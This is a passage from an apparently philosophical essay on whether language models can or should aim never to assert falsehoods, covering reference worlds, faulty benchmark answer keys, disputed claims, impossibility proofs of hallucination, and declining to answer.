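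A model's overall rate also hides large differences between kinds of question. In the gridworld, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about what it could see directly, but on 25.3% of questions about causes and effects, such as which squares a flood would cover next. Written signs sometimes raised the error rate even when they were accurate. In one gridworld level, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 42.0% of the time with an accurate notice board and 28.4% of the time without one.

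In the chess test, GPT-5.5 made one mistake in about 348 questions, and anyone can say exactly what the right answer to that question was. So relative to this reference world, zero errors is a clear aim, and a model nearly achieved it.

The answers in the Linux test are less reliable than those in the chess test, which follow from the rules of the game. A language model, GPT-5.4, wrote the Linux questions and rated whether each had a clear answer. It worked from records of how the files had changed, but it could have misread them.

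### Consistency with a source, or truth?

Outside games and simulations, nobody has a complete reference world. For general questions, Liu and colleagues recommend a limited, dated source, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a particular day. They concede that this "shifts the goal from judging absolute truth to judging referential consistency". They may seem to have saved the aim of zero hallucinations only by replacing it with an easier one.

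Agreeing with the reference world guarantees that a claim is true only if the claim is about that world. "White can capture the queen" is about the position on the board, which is the reference world, so the claim is true if it agrees with the position. A claim about who won a Nobel Prize is similar, because the prize committee's decision makes someone the winner. But "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is about Australia, and a copy of Wikipedia is only evidence about Australia, so a claim can agree with it and still be false.

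Suppose TechCorp's revenue was $1.2 billion, but a newspaper swapped the digits, and a model summarising the article writes, "TechCorp's revenue was $2.1 billion." The claim is true if the reference world is the article and false if it is the company's accounts. The zero-error goal requires the claim to match the company's actual revenue, so the model has asserted a falsehood even though it summarised the article perfectly.

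The model could have written, "According to the article, TechCorp's revenue was $2.1 billion," which is faithful to the article and true. Many readers who had asked for a summary would assume "according to the article" even if the model left it out. An investor who saw the figure in an automatic news digest might not, and would have good reason to complain.

People find it hard to judge faithfulness while ignoring truth. *Cited but Unused* (2026) studies systems that look up passages and give them to a model along with the question. Three annotators judged whether each of 120 answers came from the passages or from the model's own memory. Their majority verdict differed from an automatic label on 20 answers, and in 18 of those the automatic method had traced the answer to a passage while the annotators had traced it to the model. The paper attributes this to people reading a plainly false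 answer as the model's mistake even when it copies the passage faithfully. The verdicts suggest that when people ask whether a model made something up, they also care about whether it is true. They don't show that faithfulness is the wrong thing to measure, because the annotators' task was to find where each answer came from.

Evaluators can keep the original aim under Liu and colleagues' framework. The reference world can be "real-world facts", and an evaluator who uses Wikipedia instead can treat it as a stand-in for those facts. The aim changes only if the evaluator treats Wikipedia as correct by definition. Stating the source helps readers see which mistakes a reported score could have missed.

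### Evidence and the lucky guess

Another approach defines hallucination by what the model has evidence for. Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, distinguishes a *factual* model from a *faithful* one. Let *R*(*y*) be the state of affairs that a sentence *y* describes. Let *v*₀ give the value 1 to states of affairs that actually hold and 0 to the rest, and let *v*ₑ be an estimate of *v*₀ based on the model's evidence. Then for every output *y*:

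- a factual model has *v*₀(*R*(*y*)) = 1;
- a faithful model has *v*ₑ(*R*(*y*)) = 1.

If the evidence is correct, the two functions agree and a faithful model is also factual.

Bouyamourn requires a faithful model to have *evidential closure*, meaning that everything it outputs must be synonymous with a claim in its evidence. He proposes a procedure called Learn-Babble-Prune. In the learning stage, a program builds a collection of verified sentences, for example from an encyclopaedia, and their paraphrases. In the babbling stage, a language model generates an answer. In the pruning stage, the program prints the answer if it is in this collection, and otherwise prints "I don't know."

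Quine would have doubted that synonymy is clear enough to use this way. Requiring it also seems too strict in practice. Bouyamourn counts two sentences as synonymous if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. If the evidence contains "Canberra is the capital of Australia and lies inland", the model can't output "Canberra is the capital of Australia", because the shorter sentence would still be true if Canberra were on the coast. A summary could then never leave anything out. Elsewhere Bouyamourn describes faithful output as whatever the evidence entails, which would allow the shorter sentence, but the procedure treats each sentence as an indivisible unit, and Bouyamourn leaves the parts of sentences to later work.

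Evidential closure differs most clearly from truth-based definitions when a model guesses correctly. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had guessed Adam Kalai's birthday correctly, with no evidence for it in its training text or prompt. Kalai and colleagues would count the answer as valid because it is correct. Liu and colleagues would label it true if the reference world included birth records. Bouyamourn's procedure would reject it and print "I don't know."

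The table compares three ways of judging an answer. In the middle column, the reference world is a source document, and in the last column, the same document is the model's evidence. The document may be incomplete.

| Answer | Zero-error goal | Liu and colleagues | Bouyamourn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a wrong date from the document | Error | True of the document, so no hallucination | Faithful, but not factual |
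| Guesses a right date on which the document is silent | No error | Unknown, so no hallucination | Hallucination |
| Guesses a wrong date on which the document is silent | Error | Unknown, so no hallucination | Hallucination |

HalluWorld treats guesses as Bouyamourn does in some of its questions, where the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. A model that gives a definite answer fails, even if a fuller record would have shown that answer to be correct. GPT-5.5 failed 23.1% of these questions in the Linux test, but fewer than 3% of the questions in every other category.

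A lucky guess doesn't violate the zero-error goal, but a model that habitually guesses will soon make an error. If it picks dates at random, it has a 1 in 365 chance of getting one person's birthday right and a 1 in 133,225 chance of getting two right. A developer who wants no false assertions therefore has a strong reason to stop the model from guessing. But requiring evidence is only a means of avoiding false assertions, and it can fail, since a model that relies on a misprinted encyclopaedia can have evidence for everything it says and still be wrong.

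### When the answer key is wrong

Evaluators rarely check answers against the world directly. They use an answer key that somebody prepared in advance, and such keys contain mistakes.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked physicists for 50 research calculations whose answers had never appeared in public. Many were small results that the contributors had worked out but never prepared for publication (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any in HalluWorld, got 49 of the 50 right. At first the researchers thought it had made several more mistakes, but when they went back to the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each case, the model's answer matched the corrected solution.

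Two of the problems also did not specify a convention, so more than one answer was correct. Chandra and colleagues changed the answer key to accept answers under each convention the models had used.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six widely used benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Of 308 apparent errors, they traced 194 to a faulty question or reference answer and 95 to the software that compared the model's answer with the reference answer. The other 19 were the model's mistakes. One question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without defining the units of its spin operators, and two common definitions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

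For four of the six benchmarks, the auditors looked only at questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, so the 63% figure is not the share of faulty questions in the benchmarks as a whole. Such questions are more likely to have faulty answer keys, because a strong model usually disagrees with a wrong answer. For the same reason, as models improve, an answer marked wrong becomes less reliable evidence that the model made an error.

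Some simple factual questions have more accurate answer keys than physics problems, which need long calculations. *ListQA* (2026), a test of questions whose answers are lists, reports errors in 8 of 481 reference answers checked (1.7%), mostly because of ambiguous wording. The answers were checked against the Wikipedia tables they came from, so this figure doesn't include mistakes in Wikipedia.

*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) includes a small audit of TriviaQA, a 2017 collection of quiz questions. One sample contained 50 questions, half of which a model had apparently got wrong. An author checked the reference answers online and found three incorrect, all on questions the model had apparently got wrong. About one in eight of the apparent errors may therefore have come from the answer key rather than the model. In a second sample of 50, chosen from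 questions that at least one version of a model had answered correctly, all the reference answers were right. Across the two samples, five reference answers were incomplete because they left out other acceptable answers.

A correct answer key can also become outdated. *ECUASₙ* (2026) mentions a TriviaQA question about the last British man to reach the final of a Grand Slam tennis singles tournament. The answer changes whenever another British man reaches a final. The question needs a date, as does the sentence about the prime minister being in Paris.

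*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by researchers at Google to repair a popular test of factual recall that OpenAI released in 2024. After removing duplicates and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions. They then removed 101 because the wording was clearly ambiguous or the sources supported different answers, and another 44 because the sources gave numbers more than 5% apart. Those 145 questions were almost 12% of the set, but some of their original answers may have been right, so 12% isn't the rate of wrong answers. The researchers had also favoured questions that leading models missed, which would tend to keep questions with wrong reference answers in the set.

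For the numerical questions that remained, Haas and colleagues replaced single answers with acceptable ranges. The accepted answer for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, can be anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 degrees, which is reasonable because a city has no exact longitude. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0% to 58.4% over these three changes, although the model hadn't changed.

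The highest error rate comes from an audit that Ansari and colleagues cite. The research organisation FutureHouse concluded in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, were likely wrong.

Suppose 17 of 1,000 reference answers are false, which is about the rate in ListQA. A model that answers every question truthfully will then be marked wrong 17 times. Getting a perfect score would require giving 17 false answers, so a developer who wants a model that asserts only truths should not want a perfect score on that test.

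When the physicists who supplied the problems for TheoPhysEval found mistakes in their calculations, they changed the key. They didn't treat an answer as correct by definition if it matched the key. A follower of Rorty could say they replaced a less justified answer with a better justified one. Even on that description, the old key was open to correction, so agreement with it can't be what people mean by a correct answer.

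Researchers also tend to recheck the key only when a model disagrees with it, so they can miss errors that the model and the key share. A calculation error in the key is unlikely to match a model's answer to several digits, but both could easily repeat a popular myth, especially if they drew on the same encyclopaedia. For example, one part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) is a set of 2,104 factual questions whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, which models also train on.

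### Claims that people dispute

Rechecking a calculation can settle the answer, but it is less clear what to do when informed people keep disagreeing. Bouyamourn acknowledges that reasonable people disagree about what counts as evidence in some fields, and Liu and colleagues admit that a conflict policy may be subjective.

Historians still don't know who fired the first shot of the American War of Independence at Lexington, Massachusetts, in April 1775. The British soldiers and the colonial militiamen blamed each other. Britain governs the Falkland Islands, but Argentina claims sovereignty over them. People disagree about whether capital punishment is wrong.

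Suppose a model's answer states as fact that a militiaman fired first at Lexington. That claim is either true or false, and it may well be false. The model would pass if the evaluator's policy favoured British reports over American ones and fail if it favoured American reports, but neither policy changes who fired. If the claim is false, the model has missed the zero-error goal even though nobody can tell, so the goal is partly unverifiable.

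The claim that capital punishment is wrong is different because, like "stealing is wrong", it may be neither true nor false. A model that makes the claim has taken sides, but a developer who isn't sure whether there are moral facts can't be sure whether the model has also made an error.

Attributing views to the people who hold them is safer. A model can say that British and American witnesses blamed each other, that Britain governs the Falklands and Argentina claims them, and that opponents of capital punishment often cite the risk of executing an innocent person. These statements are true whoever is right about the dispute. They can be false if the model gets somebody's view wrong, but records of what people have said are much easier to check than claims about sovereignty or morality.

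Attributing a claim to others can mislead people in ways that a count of false assertions doesn't measure. "Some people say that the Earth is flat" is true, but it would mislead a child who asked what shape the Earth is. A question isn't open just because some people disagree about it. Someone has to judge when the evidence is strong enough for a plain assertion, and which views deserve a mention when it isn't. Two models could handle this very differently without either asserting anything false.

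Evaluators can also leave disputed claims out of the count, as Haas and colleagues did when their sources conflicted. This makes a test more reliable because it stops penalising a model for disagreeing with an arbitrary choice. But a model that confidently took one side on every disputed question would then get the same score as one that described the dispute fairly. A perfect score on the remaining questions also wouldn't prove that the model never says anything false, since it could blame the wrong side for the first shot at Lexington without the error being counted.

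### When a government sets the standard

Governments can try to decide which standard applies. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideologically neutral* models must not favour ideological positions, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to write the principles into their contracts and update their purchasing procedures by March 2026.

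The truth-seeking principle is close to the zero-error goal, and its provision for uncertainty suits a question like the one about Lexington. But the order doesn't specify the correct answers, so in a contract dispute somebody would still have to choose the sources and decide which prevail. The order also lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it objects to in AI systems. If an agency asked a model whether unconscious bias affects hiring and the model said yes, it could be accused of ideology under the order, while an evaluator who relied on published studies that support the claim might mark the answer correct. The model could avoid taking a side by describing what the studies found and how critics have answered them.

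An official decision can make some claims true. Australian law made Canberra the capital, and a government can decide which models meet its own requirements. But it can't decide in the same way whether unconscious bias affects hiring, because that depends on how employers choose between applicants. A later government could replace the order and approve the opposite answer even if employers still chose the same way.

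## Do the proofs that hallucination is inevitable defeat the aim?

Even if everyone agreed on which answers are correct, it might be impossible to build a language model that never hallucinates. Several papers contain proofs that it is, and researchers and journalists have cited them as reasons to accept the problem. Whether the proofs count against the zero-error goal depends on what counts as the truth in each proof and whether the model is allowed to decline to answer.

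### A ground truth chosen to defeat the models

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a trained model as a function that takes one string of text and returns another. The function need only be computable, meaning a computer could work out each output in finite time. They compare the model with a ground-truth function *f*, which gives the only correct output *f*(*s*) for each input *s*. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, however much it is trained, its output differs from *f*(*s*) for at least one input *s*.

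Their proof uses *diagonalisation*, a method Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose three models answer three questions as follows.

| | Capital of Australia? | 2 + 3? | Is a shark a fish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Canberra** | 5 | Yes |
| Model 2 | Canberra | **5** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Sydney | 5 | **Yes** |
| Ground truth *f* | Sydney | 6 | No |

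We construct *f* by taking each entry on the diagonal, in bold, and choosing a different answer as the "correct" one. Model 1 is then wrong about the capital, Model 2 about the sum and Model 3 about the shark. The full proof does the same with an infinite list of models and an infinite list of inputs. More training doesn't help, because each stage of a model's training has its own row, and *f* differs from every row somewhere.

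A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often. For each input, we choose an *f*(*s*) that differs from the outputs of all the models up to the same position in their list. The fifth model is then wrong about the fifth input and every later one.

In the real world, the capital of Australia is Canberra and 2 + 3 is 5. The proof shows that for any list of models a program could print out, there is *some* function that they all get wrong. It doesn't show that this function describes Australia, arithmetic or anything else people want to know about. Xu and colleagues say they define hallucination in a "formal world" to avoid "getting tangled in the difficult problem of formalizing 'correctness'" in the real one. They then conclude that real models must hallucinate too, because the formal world is part of the real world, but that can't be true of a formal world in which 2 + 3 is 6.

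The conclusion is more plausible if *f* is a task that someone might set. A user could ask a model for the answers in the bottom row of the table, and "6" would then be the correct response. On this reading, the theorem means that no model can learn every possible task from examples alone.

Even this version allows a program that makes no mistakes. The function *f* is computable, because a program can run the listed models and change their answers. So some program gives every correct output, although it isn't on the list. Xu and colleagues extend the theorem to any single computable model by giving each model its own *f*. No model is right in every possible world, but each of these worlds has a program that is always right in it. A developer who wants no false assertions only needs a model that is always right in the actual world.

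### A real question that defeats any model

Diagonalisation can also produce questions about the actual world. In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025) suggest asking a model to generate a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate. The model fails the task whatever sentence it produces, but if it replies "Snow is white", it hasn't said anything false.

A better example uses a question with a definite answer. A program could run a particular model on a particular prompt, then print "no" if the model replies "yes" and print "yes" if it replies anything else. The prompt contains the program's code and asks whether the program will print "yes". (Computer scientists know how to build this kind of self-reference.) The model is wrong if it replies "yes", because the program then prints "no", and it is also wrong if it replies "no", because the program then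 prints "yes".

We could actually write a program like this for any model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so no such model can correctly answer every yes-or-no question. But if the model replies "I don't know", the program prints "yes", and the model has asserted nothing false.

Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model will hallucinate "in some formal world" if it answers some questions outside its training data, but that world need not be ours.

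They also list practical tasks that are too hard for existing models, such as writing out every string of a given length that uses only two letters. For strings of 50 letters, the list has more than a thousand trillion entries. A model can't produce that list in any reasonable time, but it can truthfully answer that the list is too long to write out.

A model that consults outside sources can still hallucinate. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem about individual models doesn't apply to a model that consults a database, because such a model learns about the ground truth from more than training examples. But a model with a fixed database is still a computable function, so someone could construct another *f* to defeat the two together. Shi and colleagues prove that a model can avoid hallucination on a suitable task by repeating the answers of an *oracle*, a source that is always right.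 They offer this as a theory of why search tools work, but a search engine can return false results, and a model that repeats them will be wrong too.

### Objections to the diagonal argument

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu accepts that the theorems are valid but thinks they are not about what people mean by hallucination.

One of his objections is that not every error is a hallucination. A model that names Chang'an as the capital of China has outdated knowledge, and a model in a world designed to contradict it will be wrong whatever it does. This is a reasonable point about what "hallucination" means, but it doesn't make the zero-error goal any easier, because that goal rules out every false assertion, including outdated ones.

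He also points out that real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them. With enough data and storage, a model could memorise a correct output for every possible input, so it doesn't follow that a model must make infinitely many errors. Memorising them all is impossible in practice, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>470</sup> different prompts of exactly 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

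His third complaint is that the proof assumes a single correct output for each question. A question can have many right answers because people can express the same meaning in many ways, and "I don't know" differs from the stored answer without being false. But allowing many right answers does not block the proof on its own. Shi and colleagues repeat the diagonal argument with a *set* of correct answers for each input, made up of every possible output except the one the model is most likely to give. In the table's first column, "Sydney", "Perth" and "Canberra, of course" would all be correct, and only "Canberra" would be wrong.

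The proof's treatment of "I don't know" is a more serious problem. If a model's most likely reply to a question is "I don't know", Shi and colleagues' construction makes that reply incorrect. If "I don't know" always counted as acceptable, a model that always gave that reply would never hallucinate, and the theorem would be false.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki and colleagues also replace the single correct output for each input *s* with a set of acceptable outputs, *F*₀(*s*). A model *h* hallucinates on *s* if *h*(*s*) is not in *F*₀(*s*). They strengthen the negative result by showing that a single choice of acceptable outputs, with at least one for every input, can make every computable model hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. This is possible because every program is a finite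 text, so all computable models can be put on one infinite list, even though no program could print it.

They then ask how often a user would encounter one of these errors. Suppose that inputs arrive at random according to some probability distribution μ. The *hallucination probability* of a model is

HP<sub>μ</sub>(*h*) = Pr(*h*(*S*) ∉ *F*₀(*S*)),

where *S* is a random input drawn from μ. Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can make this probability as small as anyone likes, if the training data is large enough, contains only acceptable outputs and comes from the same distribution as users' inputs. More exactly, for any small positive numbers ε and ε′, enough data gives a model whose hallucination probability is below ε, with probability at least 1 − ε′ over the choice of training data. This holds whatever the acceptable outputs are, including the ones chosen to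 defeat every model.

The two results seem to conflict, but an infinite set of inputs can have a very small total probability. Number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that a user types input *i* with probability (1/2)<sup>*i*</sup>. The first input accounts for half of all use, the second for a quarter and the third for an eighth. If a model is right about the first 20 inputs and wrong about all the rest, it makes infinitely many errors, but their combined probability is

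(1/2)<sup>21</sup> + (1/2)<sup>22</sup> + (1/2)<sup>23</sup> + … = (1/2)<sup>20</sup>,

or about one in a million. Getting ten more inputs right reduces it to about one in a billion.

The training method in the proof is rote memorisation. The program stores every question in its training data with an acceptable answer, then returns the stored answer to those questions and a blank to any other. With enough data, questions it hasn't stored become very rare. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend building a product this way. For inputs of up to 20 characters from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, the method needs more than 10<sup>30</sup> training examples by their formula. They show that no method could do much better without assumptions about language. They avoid such assumptions so that their result applies to the same worst cases as the diagonal argument.

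In the proof, the program's blanks count as hallucinations whenever a blank is not an acceptable output, even though a blank asserts nothing. If "acceptable" means true, the program never asserts a falsehood, even after training on only ten examples. More data makes it useful by letting it answer more questions.

For models that do make false statements, an error probability "as small as anyone likes" is still above zero, so a service that answers a billion questions a day with an error probability of one in a billion will make about one error a day. Suzuki and colleagues compare such errors to the failures that information theorists tolerate when they compress data, and they admit that what counts as negligible may depend on the application. They also make the stronger claim that when today's models hallucinate often, the cause must be the data or the training method, since the diagonal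 argument can't explain frequent hallucination.

### If the future doesn't resemble the past

Bowen Xu replies that Suzuki and colleagues assume a *closed world*, where users' questions resemble the training data. In an *open world*, new situations and tasks keep appearing. He uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, but is then slaughtered. A model also has to extend past patterns to new cases, and Xu argues that some of those extensions are bound to be false. Training a second model to catch the errors doesn't solve the problem, because that model has to judge new cases too.

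The reply is a fair criticism of the positive theorem, which offers no protection when the questions change. But Bowen Xu relies on Hume's point that past experience can't *guarantee* a prediction, and it doesn't follow that some prediction must fail. A cautious turkey might say only that it has had food every morning so far, which would be true even on the last day.

Bowen Xu rejects this kind of caution because a machine that answers only from its records would be no better than an old-fashioned database. For example, a system given the facts that 1 + 1 = 2 and *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to work out 1 × 2. But that answer follows logically from the two facts, so the system can give it without risk of error if the facts are right. A model can go well beyond its records by deduction without assuming that the future will resemble the past. A model limited to its records and deduction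 would still have to decline to answer, or hedge, on many questions that people want answered.

### Why imitating true text produces false statements

The statistical theorem of Kalai and colleagues gives a numerical bound for *base models*, which have been through only the first stage of training, where they learn to imitate text. The theorem assumes that all the training text is true, which favours the model, and considers facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. Each training example names a person and gives either their birthday or "I don't know". A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Nature with the same bound.

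The derivation starts by estimating *M*, the probability that a new example from the same source gives a birthday that is missing from the training data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this kind of probability from the data alone. If we remove one training example at random and treat it as new, its birthday is missing from the rest of the data exactly when no other example gives it. So *M* is close to the *singleton rate*, sr, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once.

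Next, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a device that sorts answers into valid and wrong. Half the test items are valid answers from the training source and half are randomly chosen wrong dates. The device accepts a date if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/364, a threshold chosen because each person has 364 wrong dates. The model's probabilities for a birthday it hasn't seen can't depend on the correct date, so the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats that date as if it were drawn at random after training. The device can therefore do no better than a coin toss on such birthdays. Its overall error rate, *e*, is at least about *M*/2, so 2*e* is at least about sr.

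It remains to connect sorting errors with false statements. There are two ways to sort an item wrongly:

- The device accepts a wrong date. The model then has a probability above 1/364 of stating that date when someone asks, which adds directly to its rate of false statements.
- The device rejects a right date. The model then gives a low probability to something that true text contains. If it is calibrated, it produces low-probability answers about as often as they occur in true text. Almost all the low-probability answers it could produce are wrong dates, so it will mostly produce wrong ones.

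Working this out gives

err ≥ 2*e* − 2/364 − δ,

where err is the rate at which the model generates false answers. The fraction 2/364 appears because each person has at most two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures miscalibration. It compares how much of the training source and how much of the model's own output consists of answers that the model gives a probability above 1/364, and takes the difference. Putting the steps together, with at least 99% probability over the random facts and the *N* training examples,

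err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

The third term allows for luck in which examples the training data happens to contain.

Suppose that there are a billion training examples and that 20% of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the data. Then sr = 0.20, 2/364 is about 0.0055, and the third term is about 159/31,623, or 0.0050. So

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 − δ ≈ 0.19 − δ.

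In this example, a perfectly calibrated base model will give a false answer at least 19% of the time, even though every sentence it learned from was true. This bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen. For other people, it gives a random date as often as the training source would give a date. Its error rate would be at most about 20%.

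Country capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the formula sets no lower limit on errors about them. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong. But the formula doesn't explain why models have often invented references to books and articles, which also tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable way to store titles than a database.

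### Why the bound stops at base models

The bound depends on δ being small. The first stage of training tends to make δ small because it penalises the model for giving low probabilities to the training text. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to its high-probability answers, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the penalty, so training moves the model towards the correct total.

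After that stage, developers can make δ large. For example, a model could memorise all the birthdays in the example and say "I don't know" about everyone else. Nearly all of its output would then be high-probability answers. But about 20% of the training source's output is birthdays that this model would never state, so δ is about 0.20. Subtracting that from 0.19 gives a negative number, so the formula no longer implies any errors.

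Post-training can have this effect because it rewards good answers rather than faithful imitation of text. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues conclude that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". They use "calibrated" to describe how closely a model's output frequencies match those of its training text. A model that admits ignorance whenever it is ignorant is badly calibrated in this sense, but its users can tell very well when to rely on it.

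Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers questions stored in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does sums such as 3 + 8 with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

Existing products are not like that. In November 2025 the researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. It can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but all three models answered wrongly, one of them with "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". All three had been through post-training, so the bound can't explain their errors. Kalai and colleagues mostly blame tests that reward guessing.

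### Staying valid while saying more

Another group of theorems concerns *language generation in the limit*, a problem that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. A "language" here is any infinite set of valid strings, such as all the true sentences about a subject. An algorithm is given a collection of possible languages but not told which one is the target. At each step an adversary reveals a new string from the target language, and eventually reveals them all. The algorithm then has to produce a valid string that it hasn't been shown. It succeeds if it makes no more errors after a finite number of steps.

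For example, let the possible languages be the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. If the first string is 12, the algorithm can safely reply 24, because every possible language that contains 12 also contains 24. It shouldn't reply 15, because the language might be the multiples of 2. If the adversary then reveals 9, the language must be the multiples of 1 or the multiples of 3, so the algorithm can safely reply 15.

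Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can succeed for every *countable* collection, meaning one whose languages we can put in a list. This surprised people in the field because it is often impossible to work out which language is the target. But for some collections, their algorithm keeps its outputs valid by producing only a vanishing share of the target language.

*PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) describes the two extremes in a related setting. A program that only repeats its training examples never produces an invalid string but adds nothing new, while a program that might output any string covers the whole language but also produces invalid strings. Between these extremes, the results depend on how researchers measure *breadth*, the share of the language that an algorithm covers. If breadth means producing everything that is valid, then for many collections of languages an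 algorithm must either make errors or leave gaps. The conflict is milder if breadth means covering a fixed share. Kleinberg and Fan Wei found an algorithm that, for any countable collection, eventually stops making errors and covers at least half of the target language. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because strings that the adversary has already revealed don't count. The conflict returns when an algorithm must also produce the more important strings in good time, and *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) concludes that hallucination can then be kept rare but not eliminated.

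In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) ask what changes if an algorithm may keep making errors forever at a limited rate. The rate is the long-run share of steps with an error, so it can be zero even if the errors never stop. For example, an algorithm that errs only at square-numbered steps (1, 4, 9, 16, ...) has made 1,000 errors after a million steps, a share of 0.1%, and the share keeps falling towards zero.

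They prove that for some collections, no algorithm can eventually stop making errors, but some algorithm can keep its long-run error rate at zero. For any error rate above zero, there is a collection for which that rate is the lowest possible. There is also a collection for which an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a valid string.

Allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth. For one collection of languages, an algorithm can eventually stop making errors while covering a vanishing share of the language, and no amount of hallucination would let it cover more. For another, an algorithm can achieve an error rate of 10% and a breadth of 30%, and it can't improve either by accepting a worse result on the other.

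The collections of languages that force errors to continue forever are all uncountable, so these results don't prove that some hallucination is unavoidable. The languages that somebody can define in a finite text form a countable collection, since we can list all finite texts. Under the original theorem, an algorithm can stop making errors on such a collection. But the algorithm may never detect that it has made its last error, and the theory doesn't require that a computer could run it.

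The theory also requires an output at every step, so an algorithm that isn't sure yet has to guess. An assistant that can say "I don't know" doesn't have to. The zero-error goal also doesn't require breadth. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore treats the substantive question as how many inputs a model that never hallucinates can be guaranteed to answer.

### The sceptic's dilemma

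A sceptic can combine these proofs with the earlier argument about truth to conclude that developers should give up the aim. If there is a fixed mapping from sentences to truth values, the theorems show that zero errors is unattainable, and if there is no such mapping, "zero errors" means nothing.

One proof uses a program that contradicts the model to show that no model with fixed replies can answer every yes-or-no question correctly. Another shows that a base model that faithfully imitates text will make false statements about rare facts. Neither proof rules out a model that asserts only truths, and several of the papers describe one, such as a program that repeats true sentences it has stored or a database with a calculator. The proofs would defeat the aim only if the aim were to answer everything correctly.

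The proofs make it incoherent to aim for a model that answers every question correctly, but they leave open the less demanding aim of a model that never says anything false. A sceptic might say that a model ruled out by mathematics seems to be like a round square, so that aiming for it is incoherent and not just too ambitious. Squaring the circle with ruler and compass supports this comparison. People understood the problem well enough to work on it for two thousand years, but nobody can describe a successful construction, because a proof in 1882 showed that none exists. Similarly, if a model has to answer the question about the contradictory program with "yes" or "no", nobody can describe a correct answer for it to give. The less demanding aim is still coherent, because we can describe a calculator that makes no false statements, and people have built them.

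Even if no fixed mapping covers the whole language, some sentences, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", can still be determinately false, so the aim remains meaningful. The dilemma leaves out this possibility, which is the most likely one. Some tasks would remain hard, since either definite answer to the question about the contradictory program is still determinately false.

The theorems don't need a complete mapping either. Suzuki and colleagues allow several acceptable answers to a question. Kalai and colleagues work with an abstract set of errors instead of defining hallucination, and compare this to the theory of how programs learn to sort pictures of dogs and cats, which doesn't depend on deciding what to do with a picture of both. A sceptic can fairly object that stipulating a set of errors doesn't show that real language contains any. But a sceptic who thinks it contains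 none can't use the theorems as evidence about real models, because the claim that every model hallucinates would then be as meaningless as the claim that some model never does.

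## Can a model avoid all errors by declining to answer, and at what cost?

The programs that escape the impossibility proofs do so by leaving questions unanswered. James observed in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that people can avoid error in the same way. He described "We must know the truth" and "we must avoid error" as "two separable laws". Someone who gives up a false belief may adopt another false one, or may believe nothing on the subject, which avoids error without gaining any truth.

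James was arguing against the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. James compared this to a general telling his troops never to fight, in case one of them gets hurt. He still thought it wise to suspend judgement on most scientific questions, because they can wait, whereas a court has to rule on the best evidence available. He thought the intellect alone can't settle how much error a person should risk for the sake of truth, because the answer depends partly on their hopes and fears.

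James wrote about belief, but the distinction applies equally to assertion. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question never gives a wrong answer, so it perfectly obeys the command to avoid error. But its coverage, the share of questions to which it gives a definite answer, is zero.

### A fixed list and a calculator

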